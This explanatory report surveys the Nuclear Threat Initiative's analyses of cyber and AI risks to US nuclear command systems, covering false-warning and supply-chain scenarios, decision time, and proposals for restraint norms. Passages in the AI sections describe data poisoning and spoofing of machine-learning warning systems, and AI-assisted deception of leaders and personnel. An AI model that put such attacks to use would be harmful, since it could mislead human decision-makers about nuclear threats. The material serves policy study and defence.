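# The Nuclear Threat Initiative on Cyber and AI Threats to Nuclear Command Systems

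## What does NTI say a cyberattack could do to nuclear command systems?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a US nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophic attacks with nuclear, biological, radiological, chemical and cyber weapons. Former Senator Sam Nunn and the philanthropist Ted Turner founded it in 2001. Since 2018, NTI has warned that hackers could cause a mistaken nuclear launch, help someone use a weapon without authority, or destroy the confidence that nuclear deterrence depends on.

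Much of that danger involves nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders.

### From sensor to launch crew

American NC3 consists of roughly 250 ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how these systems warn of an attack. Infrared satellites detect a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places including Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track its course. Warning centres combine the satellite and radar data before telling the president and military leaders whether an attack is under way. The Congressional Research Service explains that the two sources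 work on different physical principles, so a fault or trick of the light that causes a false reading in one should not affect the other.

If the president orders a strike, command posts send Emergency Action Messages to the crews of missile silos, bombers and submarines. One is the Global Operations Center at the Omaha headquarters of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces. Aircraft serve as flying command posts in case an attack destroys those on the ground.

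Nuclear command systems must meet two requirements that planners call "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after an attack has damaged the network, and they must never go off by accident or without the president's authority. Cortino and Murphy describe the two requirements as in opposition. Each extra lock or check that blocks a false order is also another point at which a genuine order can fail. A hacker could threaten the first requirement by cutting a link, or the second by forging a warning or an order.

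The short time for a decision makes this worse. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can reach the United States from Russia in under thirty minutes. An incoming strike could destroy American ICBMs in their fixed silos, so the United States keeps the option of firing them after it detects an attack but before the warheads land, which is called launch on warning. Detecting the attack, assessing it, calling the president and sending the order all take up part of the thirty minutes, leaving the president a few minutes to decide whether to launch missiles that cannot be recalled.

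### The 2018 report and its reasoning

In September 2018, NTI published *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), which presented the results of a study group it had convened two years earlier. Page Stoutland was NTI's vice president for scientific and technical affairs, and Samantha Pitts-Kiefer was senior director of its nuclear policy programme. The group included former officials, retired officers and outside experts. Among its members were former STRATCOM commander General Eugene Habiger, the academic Andrew Futter and the cybersecurity specialist Herb Lin.

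The group met in September 2016 and June 2017. At the first meeting, members agreed that the cyber threat was a real concern and began to identify the systems and types of attack that mattered most. At the second, they analysed four scenarios. Members also commented on NTI's draft but did not have to endorse every conclusion, so the findings are NTI's own. The work dealt mainly with US systems. NTI left other countries for a later phase and assumed in the meantime that they faced similar problems.

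Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer use "nuclear weapons systems" to mean the weapons themselves and the systems for planning, early warning, communication and delivery, all of which an attacker might target. Their argument starts from a 2013 study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The Board concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical information technology would work under attack from a "sophisticated and well-resourced opponent". It knew of no technical approach that would protect the Defense Department comprehensively. In a second study, in 2017, the Board recommended that the Pentagon build a "thin line" of key nuclear and non-nuclear strike systems able to withstand cyberattack.

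NTI argues that the government must assume any system with digital parts may already contain an intruder. Attackers could get in through the new digital components that periodic upgrades add to old weapons and delivery systems, since much of the manufacturing takes place outside secure foundries. They could also get in through the civilian electric grid, which nuclear forces depend on but defence officials do not control. An insider could introduce malicious software, either deliberately or through carelessness. Better cybersecurity reduces these risks but does not remove them, so technical measures alone cannot restore full confidence. NTI concludes that nuclear policy and posture must also change, meaning the rules for using the weapons and how the forces are deployed and kept on alert.

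The first step in NTI's argument is the weakest. As NTI quotes it, the Board's finding concerned critical information technology across the Defense Department. The Board had not yet reached a finding on the nuclear deterrent in particular, and called for immediate action to assess whether it could survive the worst cyber threats. NTI's later steps are better supported because they need only the weaker premise that nobody can rule out a compromise.

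### Four scenarios

The first scenario is a false warning. During a crisis with Russia, screens at North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) show many incoming missiles in the middle of the night. The president's aides know that someone may have spoofed the system by feeding it false data, but they do not have time to find out. If they wait and the attack is real, the United States may lose a large part of its deterrent. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that an attacker could produce such a warning by tampering with infrared sensors before delivery or by inserting false alerts into the computers that pass warnings along.

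NTI cites two past false alarms as precedents. In 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD generated warnings of a missile attack, and staff identified the error in the minutes before the president would have had to decide. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five missiles. NTI says the scenario could "Absolutely" happen, its firmest wording for any of the four scenarios. Comparing satellite and radar data is a good defence against a mistake like the Soviet one, since a false reading from one type of sensor would lack support from the other. It offers less protection against a fault like the one in 1980, which was in a computer rather than a sensor. An intruder who reached the point where the data streams meet would not have to fool the satellites or the radars.

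It is harder to say who would fake a missile attack. NTI thinks the most plausible culprit is a non-state group or a third party, and that a state would be more likely to blind the warning system to hide a real attack. This makes sense as a judgment about motive, since a state that made itself appear to be attacking would invite retaliation. But the Defense Science Board's warning was about opponents with great skill and resources, which few non-state groups have, so the culprits NTI finds most plausible may lack the means.

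In the second scenario, an attacker cuts communications, so Russian commanders who receive an improbable warning of incoming missiles cannot reach their American counterparts to check it. An attacker could also cut communications between political leaders and the military, or between operators and their weapons. If the break affected dual-use systems, which serve both conventional and nuclear forces, the victim could mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. NTI calls these variants plausible. Its main precedent is a 2010 hardware failure that cut contact with 50 nuclear-armed ICBMs in Wyoming for about 45 minutes. "A cyberattack could have done the same," Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write, though they do not show how an attacker would have got in. They also cite two cases of actual hacking or malware. In 2015, attackers who had shut down part of Ukraine's power grid also flooded the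 power company's telephone lines, and in 2003 a computer worm called Slammer disabled safety displays at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio for five hours.

The third scenario is a corrupted supply chain. Someone inserts malicious code into a component of a weapon or delivery system, where it lies dormant until a crisis. The code might stop the weapon from working. NTI considers discovery of the code perhaps more likely and most dangerous, because leaders would not know what the intruder intended or how many other systems had the same flaw. A false claim to have planted such code could do similar damage if people believed it. In the most extreme outcome, which NTI labels "least likely", the loss of confidence could tempt an adversary to strike, or push the United States to use its weapons before it lost them.

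The precedents for this scenario are warnings rather than incidents. Industry speakers at a 2016 Air Force Studies Board workshop said that the defence supply chain was open to compromise, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads, had voiced concern about foreign components. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that NNSA officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that existing warheads contain little vulnerable information technology because they are so old. The officials expected that models due to enter the stockpile after 2030 might contain more. FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration* says GAO also found that NNSA had fully carried out only four of six basic cybersecurity requirements in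 its ordinary computer systems, including some used in weapons design. For the warheads themselves, this scenario is more a problem of the 2030s than of 2018, but their age does not protect the satellites and communications networks around them.

In the fourth scenario, a nuclear weapon is stolen. Political unrest breaks out in a European country that hosts American nuclear weapons, the security systems at the base fail, and weeks later a weapon is found to be missing. NTI points to the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey. Incirlik Air Base, where the United States stored nuclear weapons, lost power, US aircraft could not fly, and the authorities detained the Turkish base commander on suspicion of involvement. NTI's account of these events does not involve hacking. NTI says the scenario "should be of concern", a milder judgment than the one it makes about false warning. It considers a related danger,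 a forged launch order sent through a compromised command system, less credible than its other scenarios, though the risk may grow.

### Nine recommendations and the question of time

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer make nine recommendations. To reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, they want governments to create options for longer decision time, agree on norms against cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems, and make those systems and NC3 better able to survive an attack. To protect the deterrent, they want the Pentagon to secure and diversify its critical systems, address cyber risks in its modernisation plans, and maintain a group of experts it can call in quickly. To prevent unauthorised use, they propose stronger security for the weapons, with regular reviews of how physical and cyber attacks might combine. They also recommend a dialogue with Russia and wider international cooperation.

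Several modernisation programmes were under way when NTI wrote. The Congressional Budget Office has since put the cost of sustaining and modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. New equipment lets designers build in security, but it also adds more software and connections, so NTI suggests keeping some non-digital systems and using varied components so that one flaw cannot disable several systems at once.

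Of NTI's proposals, giving leaders more time to decide follows most directly from its reasoning. No plausible improvement in cybersecurity would let a leader dismiss the possibility that a warning is false. Leaders therefore need time to check, and extra time "may be the only way to compensate". NTI's proposal includes possible changes in alert status, which would leave some missiles unable to launch within minutes. NTI also calls for better means to confirm or refute early warning data and for mutual steps with other countries, and it insists that the United States keep the ability to respond effectively to a real attack. But silo-based missiles may not survive a delay, so a president can have more time only by accepting their possible loss or by relying on other forces.

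The study group disagreed about one idea for escaping this dilemma, called "decide under attack". A president who learned of an incoming strike would order retaliation at once, but the order would take effect only after a set period, such as ten hours. It might also depend on another condition, such as confirmation that a nuclear attack had occurred and who was responsible. Supporters argued that the president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, and that an attacker would still face certain retaliation, which would strengthen deterrence.

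Opponents feared that a delayed order for a nuclear attack would be easier to give, and they doubted that anyone could reliably reverse it. News of the order might leak and provoke another country to strike first. Some members also objected that if the president were incapacitated during the delay, retaliation would go ahead without a new human decision, regardless of the attack's actual scale and with doubtful legal standing. NTI did not take a side and asked for more study.

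An attacker could make either version of decide under attack fail the always/never demand. If the order runs unless the president cancels it, an attacker who fakes a warning and then cuts communications could turn a false alarm into a launch. If the order lapses unless a confirming signal arrives, the same attacker could block the signal and prevent retaliation for a real strike. Both versions also need forces and communications that last ten hours into a nuclear war. Submarines at sea are the natural choice of forces, because they provide much of the United States' second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Cortino and Murphy note that experts often question whether the communications would survive. Decide under attack would therefore put less pressure on the president's judgement but more on the network that NTI considers vulnerable.

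### The evidence, and what officials have found since

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer acknowledge that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on nuclear weapons systems. The real incidents they cite involving nuclear forces, in 1980, 1983, 2010 and 2016, came from technical faults, misread sensor data and a coup, while those involving malicious software or hacking struck civilian targets. The accidents show that a small fault can produce a false warning or cut off contact with a missile squadron, but not that an outsider could cause such a fault deliberately and at a chosen moment. The political scientist Jon Lindsay has stressed how difficult it would be to penetrate NC3 at all.

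NTI gives no probabilities, saying only that the likelihood of each scenario varies with the attacker and will change over time. Outsiders could hardly be more precise about systems this secret. *Developing Options to Address Cyber Threats to Nuclear Weapons*, NTI's web page for the project, says that "little is understood" about the threat because of this secrecy. The case for action therefore rests on how terrible the consequences would be and on the lack of any proof that the systems are safe.

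The government was more confident in public. In early 2018 the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, acknowledged new cyber threats to NC3 but maintained that the system "remains assured and effective". Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer replied that this could at best be a "point-in-time assessment". They were right that no such assurance can last, since new software flaws appear all the time, but the same objection applies to the Defense Science Board study they preferred, which was by then five years old. Neither side published test results. Defense Daily's *DoD Needs Better Evaluation Of Potential Cyber Attacks On Nuclear Systems* reported that an earlier STRATCOM commander, General Robert Kehler, had already told senators he did not believe the nuclear systems were significantly vulnerable but said they still needed a complete test.

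Congress has since made such testing routine. A December 2017 law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* (2021), requires the commanders of STRATCOM and US Cyber Command to assess every year whether nuclear command and control could keep operating through a cyberattack by Russia, China or another serious opponent. Each commander must also state how confident they are in the deterrent against a top-tier cyber threat. The reports go to the defence committees of Congress. Their contents are not public, but the first evidently identified substantial work to be done, because Congress then required a plan, with a schedule and resources, for carrying out its findings. The requirement was due to end in 2027, but a later version of the U.S. Code extends it to the end of 2032.

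The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which sends friendly hackers against military networks to find their weaknesses, has disclosed a little more. In *FY19 Cybersecurity*, DOT&E reported that it had taken part in classified assessments of NC3 throughout the year, and that the Pentagon's most senior leaders had received the results and greatly increased their attention to the subject. It advised defenders of military networks in general to assume intrusions in "every system and network", which is very close to NTI's own premise. In its fiscal year 2023 report, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, DOT&E saw progress on NC3, but testing was hampered because the system lacked the capacity to support operations and tests at the same time, and because modernisation kept changing it. DOT&E was funding a virtual copy of some older NC3 systems so that its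 hackers could practise without risk to the real ones.

Two weeks after NTI's report, Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018) summarised GAO's best-known finding on the subject, that tests had routinely found mission-critical flaws in weapons under development. The finding supports NTI's general claim about digital weapons, but it is less relevant to NC3 because GAO was not reviewing those systems.

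In June 2025 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General completed its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which deals with the period after a nuclear attack and not specifically with hacking. The report is classified, and the office has released no redacted version. On 12 January 2026 the office opened an audit of exactly the issue that NTI had raised. According to its *Project Announcement* (2026), the auditors will judge how effectively the Pentagon has reduced cybersecurity risks in "high-risk" NC3 systems. As of early December 2026 the office appears to have published no findings from the audit.

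## How does AI change the danger, in NTI's account?

NTI's 2018 warnings were mainly about intruders. As the Pentagon began to replace its Cold War equipment, NTI also warned that software the United States installs on purpose can mislead the people who rely on it, even if no one has tampered with it. NTI developed this idea in four texts between 2020 and 2026. The first two deal mostly with artificial intelligence (AI) inside nuclear weapons systems, and the later two with its effect on the people and information around those systems.

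### Machine learning in the modernisation plans

Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, studied how much digital technology the United States was adding to its nuclear forces. They read the military's and the Department of Energy's budget requests for fiscal years 2020 and 2021, along with official statements and press reports, and NTI interviewed 17 specialists. They used no classified material. Of the 46 programmes in their sample, 41 would add new or upgraded digital parts. Eleven would add automation or machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by people. The Navy ran five of the 11, and the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the warheads, ran none.

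The count is least reliable for NC3, because many NC3 programmes do not appear separately in the budget documents. It also does not measure how dangerous each programme is. One of the 11 programmes was an automatic backup-power switch for Minuteman III missile sites, whose failure would not affect launch controls. Another was FORGE, the ground system for a new generation of infrared warning satellites, which was to use machine learning to process launch data from many kinds of sensor. Supporters expected FORGE to give the president more time to decide. Dumbacher and Stoutland accepted that machine learning might make warning data generally more reliable, but feared a false alarm that nobody could explain.

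They found no plan to let a machine decide whether to launch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had named nuclear command and control as the one area where he would hesitate to add AI. But the budget requests included limited roles for machine learning in NC3, such as Navy software for detecting intrusions.

Dumbacher and Stoutland advised the Pentagon to treat digital security and reliability as seriously as cost, schedule and performance, and to set minimum standards a system must meet before it joins the nuclear forces. They also wanted independent testers to look for failures outside the conditions designers had expected. The late discovery of a problem with one electrical part delayed the B61-12 bomb by almost two years and added up to $700 million to its cost. Their third recommendation was to reconsider nuclear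 policy as the technology changed, but they did not specify what should change. Some of their interviewees wanted to take missiles off high alert or scrap the land-based ones. Others thought land-based missiles might be less exposed to hacking than bombers or submarines, and therefore worth keeping as insurance.

### How AI can fail

The following year NTI published *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller 2021), which judged possible uses of AI one by one. Jill Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and M. Nina Miller was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote before ChatGPT was released, about rule-based programs and the machine learning of the time, so their technical claims are now dated, but the weaknesses they described still matter.

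Brittle failure happens when a system is used in a situation that its rules or training data did not cover. A program that has worked well for years can then fail completely. Nuclear warning is a difficult case because engineers have data from missile tests, but very little on warning systems going wrong and none on a large nuclear attack. They must fill the gaps with simulated data, which may contain mistakes.

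In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds false examples to the training data so that the system learns the wrong patterns. Its operators may not find out until it makes a mistake as a result. An attacker can also spoof a trained system. Researchers had already shown that software could misidentify an image after changes too small for a person to see.

The usual safeguard against both problems is a human in the loop, meaning that a person makes the critical decision. Automation bias weakens this safeguard. Some research suggested that people distrust a machine's advice at first but later accept it even against their own expert judgement. There was also pressure to loosen this safeguard for speed. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that for missile detection he preferred a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine without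 approving each step.

### Which uses did NTI's authors favour?

Hruby and Miller were most favourable to using AI in communications, where it could detect intruders and reroute messages around damaged links. A country under attack would then be less afraid of losing contact with its forces. They judged this the least risky use of AI and probably good for strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first or feels pressed to do so. But the AI would also give hackers a new target, and they advised trying it in less dangerous military systems first.

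They also saw benefits in decision support, where AI combines information from many sources and may suggest responses. In a panic, such a system might show leaders that no mass attack was under way. The main danger was that an error in a conventional battlefield system could pass into NC3, since the Pentagon planned to connect the two. They suggested requiring decision-support systems to include a non-nuclear option in any list they produce.

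Hruby and Miller objected most firmly to automated retaliatory launch. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called Dead Hand, which entered service in the 1980s. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. A person still made the decision, but with little information except the system's report. Hruby and Miller cited a warning from the risk researcher Anthony Barrett that Perimeter might mistake a meteorite strike for an American attack. They concluded that states should avoid automated launch. They also called for a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons, which would choose their own routes or targets, until the technology was better understood. They acknowledged that such weapons might strengthen a country's second-strike capability by evading missile defences,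 but an opponent could not predict what the weapons would do and might assume the worst.

A state might want automated launch to make its nuclear threats more believable, a motive that these technical warnings do not address. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automation has that effect. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer would carry it out regardless of the consequences unless programmed to take them into account. The study asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help, and it randomly varied the kind of threat. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than vague ones. All three samples gave some evidence that automation strengthened them further, though the paper calls that evidence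 "somewhat inconsistent".

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they warn that a country such as Russia might use one to defend conquered territory, whereas Perimeter was meant for retaliation. Answers about an imaginary crisis are weak evidence of what a government would do in a real one, but the finding still exposes a gap in NTI's case. An automated threat is frightening because control might be lost, so proving that the system is unreliable might not dissuade a government that wants to frighten its opponents.

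### Why better warning could make things worse

Hruby and Miller saw both benefits and risks in using AI for early warning. AI could combine data from existing satellites and radars faster and help distinguish a missile from a harmless object, giving a president more time and better information. They considered this use probably stabilising if engineers could control the risk of errors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp similarly wrote that misuse of AI in nuclear operations could be world-ending, but that good use could improve warning and make second-strike forces more resilient.

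China and North Korea depend heavily on mobile land-based missiles, which are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. If a new network of satellites, with AI to search the images, could spot those missiles as crews prepared them for launch, American leaders would get earlier notice of an attack. But Chinese and North Korean leaders would have reason to fear that the United States could destroy their missiles first, and might build more of them, adopt launch on warning, or plan to use them early in a war.

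Here the danger comes from AI that works, so better testing would not remove it. The system may not have to work, since other governments will respond to what they believe it can do. Similarly, the United States would see sensors that track hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at very high speed, as a source of warning time, while Russia would see them as part of a missile defence that threatens its ability to retaliate. This reasoning has held up better than the paper's technical forecasts because it depends more on rival states' fears than on any particular kind of AI.

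Hruby and Miller recommended more research on making AI fail safely, published openly where possible. They also called for international talks and for nuclear-armed states to commit publicly that nuclear use will always require human authorisation.

### Attacking the people in the system

By 2025 NTI had come to think that a commitment to human control would not be enough. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, the first report of NTI's FutureSafe programme, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology. They present the range of answers rather than a consensus, and often attribute an idea to "one interviewee" or "several". The interviewees included Ernest Moniz, then NTI's chief executive, and others who had worked on its earlier studies, such as Hruby and Herb Lin. The report is therefore a good guide to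 what people close to the subject worry about, but not to how likely those dangers are.

One worry is that an attacker could corrupt the information a leader relies on. In the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, so the president's sources of information are a valuable target. An attacker could combine faked audio or video of a trusted adviser with poisoned data, false stories in the media and strikes on selected sensors. The attacker might aim to provoke a mistaken launch, to make the president doubt a genuine warning, or to create doubt about whether American forces would obey or their weapons would work. One interviewee also warned that briefings written by AI look so polished that a president may assume experienced staff have already weighed the evidence.

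AI could also help attackers target the people who operate nuclear weapons. Companies collect and sell data from these people's phones, apps and purchases, and AI can search it to find out who works with the weapons and what might upset or tempt them. An attacker could then harass, deceive or blackmail many of them at once through private messages that their commanders never see. Existing security checks aim to keep unreliable people out of these jobs, and do much less to protect reliable people from a campaign designed around their weaknesses.

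The evidence for the first step, finding people through their data, is fairly strong. Russia blamed its soldiers' use of mobile phones for a Ukrainian missile strike that killed 89 of them on New Year's Day 2023. The evidence for mass manipulation is weaker. Shaw and colleagues cite research in which a computer judged people's personalities from their social media activity better than their spouses could, but making a missile officer fail at a chosen moment is much harder than learning that the officer is anxious. The report gives no example of anyone manipulating members of a nuclear force in this way.

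These two dangers explain why the authors call a human in the loop "necessary but insufficient". The rule determines who makes the decision, but it does not ensure that the person has true information, enough time, or the ability to check a machine's output. US policy already covers more than the launch decision. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. That wording includes warning and advice, but an officer who passes on an AI assessment without being able to check it would still meet the requirement.

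Shaw and colleagues also describe benefits. More sensors and faster analysis could reduce false warnings, large groups of small satellites could make NC3 harder to disable, and AI could help rivals find a way out of a crisis. They recommend that Congress create a national commission on nuclear security innovation to study weaknesses in networks and among personnel. They also recommend new bodies and incentives to bring commercial technology into nuclear security more quickly. This second proposal is in tension with their own finding that dependence on commercial technology has given attackers more targets.

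### Would several models be safer than one?

The report suggests a "multi-model rule" for early warning. Several distinct AI models would analyze the data and vote, so that one model's error could not raise an alarm by itself.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose that each of three models mistakes a harmless event, such as a space launch, for an attack 1% of the time, and that an alarm requires two votes. If their errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, which is less than a thirtieth of the rate for one model alone. If all three make the same mistakes because of a shared flaw, the rate stays near 1% and voting doesn't help. Even if only a tenth of each model's false alarms come from a shared flaw, the combined rate is about 0.12%, four times the figure for independent models.

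Different models are likely to share flaws. Real data are so scarce that developers may train them on the same missile tests and similar simulations. The models may all receive their information from the same satellites. The rule would also do little against an intruder who altered the data before they reached the models. To get the rule's full benefit, the Pentagon would need separate training data and sensors as well as separate models.

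Requiring all three models to agree before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms to one in a million if their errors were independent. But if each model missed 5% of real attacks, the combined system would miss about 14%, because a single model's miss would prevent the alarm. Voting therefore does not solve the always/never problem, and someone still has to choose which error to tolerate.

### AI around the launch decision

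Isabelle Williams, who co-wrote the 2025 report, took the argument further in September 2026. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, she writes that AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, and could shape how leaders detect threats, interpret warnings and judge an enemy's intentions. She asks what human control means when leaders depend on assessments written by AI, or need AI to keep up with fast-moving events. She adds that most builders of advanced AI do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. She proposes a new kind of fail-safe review.

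Williams's examples of AI already in use come from conventional wars, in Ukraine and Iran. The Pentagon seems to be moving slowly on nuclear uses. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that these are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some work continues on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. Even so, AI could influence a nuclear decision without anyone installing it in NC3, because a president in a crisis would rely on the same intelligence agencies and many of the same satellites as in a conventional war.

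A more sceptical article, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that nuclear use will always be a political decision. It cites the lack of data for training a machine to fight a nuclear war and a US law for fiscal year 2025 that calls for a human in the loop. This argument addresses the fear that a computer will launch the missiles better than it addresses the concern of Williams, who expects a human to decide and worries about what that person will have been told.

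### AI as a hacker's tool

Attackers could also use AI against NC3, even if the Pentagon never installs any in it. In 2021 Hruby and Miller reported that experts did not think attackers were yet using AI successfully to improve their methods. That has changed. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

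These results affect a weak point in NTI's 2018 argument: the groups it thought most likely to fake a missile attack seemed to lack the skill to do it. If a model can supply part of that skill, more of these groups could become dangerous. Models also help defenders, especially if defenders get the strongest ones first.

The results do not show that AI can break into an isolated military network. An attacker still needs a way in, and skill at exploiting software flaws does not provide one if the network has no internet connection. Much NC3 software is also old or custom-made, so outsiders cannot easily obtain a copy to study or practise on. An attacker would probably need a corrupt supplier, a careless technician or an insider, and would then have to produce a false warning consistent enough with other sensors to be believed. AI might help by impersonating a colleague or writing the code to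 plant, but Epoch AI's review did not test that whole sequence.

Isolation may also protect the new systems less than the old ones. Dumbacher and Stoutland described FORGE as an open system that would accept data from other sensors, run applications from many developers and use cloud storage. They also expected NC3 to share parts of the Pentagon's new conventional command network. Each connection has a military purpose, but it also gives an attacker with a capable AI model another place to start an attack.

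## Would a promise not to hack nuclear command systems hold?

Better defences cannot rule out intrusions, so NTI's 2018 report also recommended a restraint norm. This is a shared rule or pledge that states will not conduct cyber operations against each other's nuclear weapons systems.

### What NTI asked for

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer describe the norm in three ways: first as norms "to restrict cyber weapons use" against nuclear weapons systems, then as norms to "limit state cyber activity", and later as an agreement "to refrain from using cyberattacks". The difference matters for spying. They define a cyberattack as a deliberate action to alter, disrupt, deceive, degrade or destroy computer systems or the information in them. A spy who copies messages and leaves everything running has arguably done none of these, so a pledge against cyberattacks would still allow espionage. Yet their case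 for the norm starts with a "cyber intrusion", possibly unintentional, that the victim takes for the start of an attempt to disable its deterrent. Only the wording about "state cyber activity" is broad enough to cover that danger.

They wanted the United States to start with Russia, in talks that would also cover interference by third parties, and then to widen the dialogue, giving priority to Russia and China. They admitted it would be awkward to negotiate with the countries the hackers came from. They also wanted officials at every level to understand that a cyberattack on a nuclear system could have catastrophic consequences. A government can teach its own staff this without a foreign partner.

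### How spying could look like an attack

Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes the danger as a "cybersecurity dilemma". Suppose that during a crisis, technicians find a rival's software in the network that carries launch orders. The software may only be copying messages, but spies and saboteurs get into networks by the same methods, and it could download something destructive later. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, began as reconnaissance.

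The technicians cannot prove that the intruder meant no harm, or that they have found everything. Their leaders know that a successful attack on NC3 would disable the nuclear deterrent with little loss to the attacker. Because they may lose the ability to give orders if they wait, the leaders have a reason to strike the rival's forces while they still can, even if the rival was only spying.

The last step is the least certain. Lindsay points out that leaders who learn their systems are failing might decide they would lose a war and back down. He lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation, but judges only four plausible and stresses that all are very unlikely. An intrusion found in peacetime would mostly add to the mistrust in the next crisis.

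Lindsay is most worried about an attack that the victim never finds. An example with invented numbers shows why. Two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 20 by fighting a war, whoever wins. If both think the attacker has a 50% chance of winning, the attacker expects 50 − 20 = 30 from war and will accept any settlement worth at least that much. The defender also expects 30, so it will give up as much as 70. Any settlement that gives the attacker between 30 and 70 is better for both than war.

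Suppose the attacker secretly disables the defender's NC3 and believes its chance of winning has risen to 95%. It expects 75 from a war and will not settle for less. The defender hasn't noticed the attack and still offers at most 70, so they cannot agree. The attacker could explain why it is so confident, but then the defender would repair the network.

A real nuclear war would be far worse than a loss of 20, which leaves much more room for a settlement. The danger is greatest if the attacker believes its hack would also prevent most of the retaliation. Lindsay considers such a thorough attack very difficult, but the attacker only has to believe it has worked.

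### Why states would want to keep their access

Spying on a rival's NC3 in peacetime can help a state learn how that rival would fight, and disabling it in wartime could limit the damage from the rival's missiles. During the Cold War, an American programme called Canopy Wing combined electronic warfare and information operations to weaken Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Lindsay reports that Warsaw Pact officials who learned of it through espionage said it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". More recently, the United States may have used cyber and electronic methods against North Korea's missile programme.

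Chinese experts worry about the same methods. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, connects this concern to the American "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to stop enemy missiles before they take off, partly by cutting off their command systems. Jiang describes trust between the United States and China on cybersecurity as very low. The US blames China for the hacking campaigns known as "Typhoon". In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence that the US National Security Agency had been attacking China's National Time Service Center since 2022.

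Lindsay considers the most dangerous pairing to be a small nuclear power with weak cyber defences and a larger one that is good at hacking, such as North Korea and the United States. The United States would probably be least willing to give up its access to North Korea's systems, since hacking might stop a missile that its interceptors would miss. Lindsay rates the risk for the United States, Russia and China as moderate. NTI's order of priority therefore starts with countries that have something to offer each other rather than with the most unstable rivalry.

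A ban on spying could also remove a source of reassurance. Lindsay notes that a state might probe a rival's NC3 to confirm that its deterrent works. This probing would usually help stability if the rival did not find out. A pledge that allowed spying would be easier to accept, but it would not resolve the cybersecurity dilemma.

### Why nobody could check

Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer write that a pledge not to attack the systems supporting a country's deterrent would be hard to agree on and "essentially impossible to verify". Satellites that can count missile silos cannot detect malicious code. An inspector would need access to either the victim's most secret networks or the files of the suspected attacker's intelligence agencies. A government that caught an intruder might also keep quiet to avoid revealing how it had done so.

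Lindsay argues that proposals for cyber arms control are "inherently incredible". Hacking depends on deception, so a pledge not to hack is in effect a promise not to lie, which someone who intended to lie would also make.

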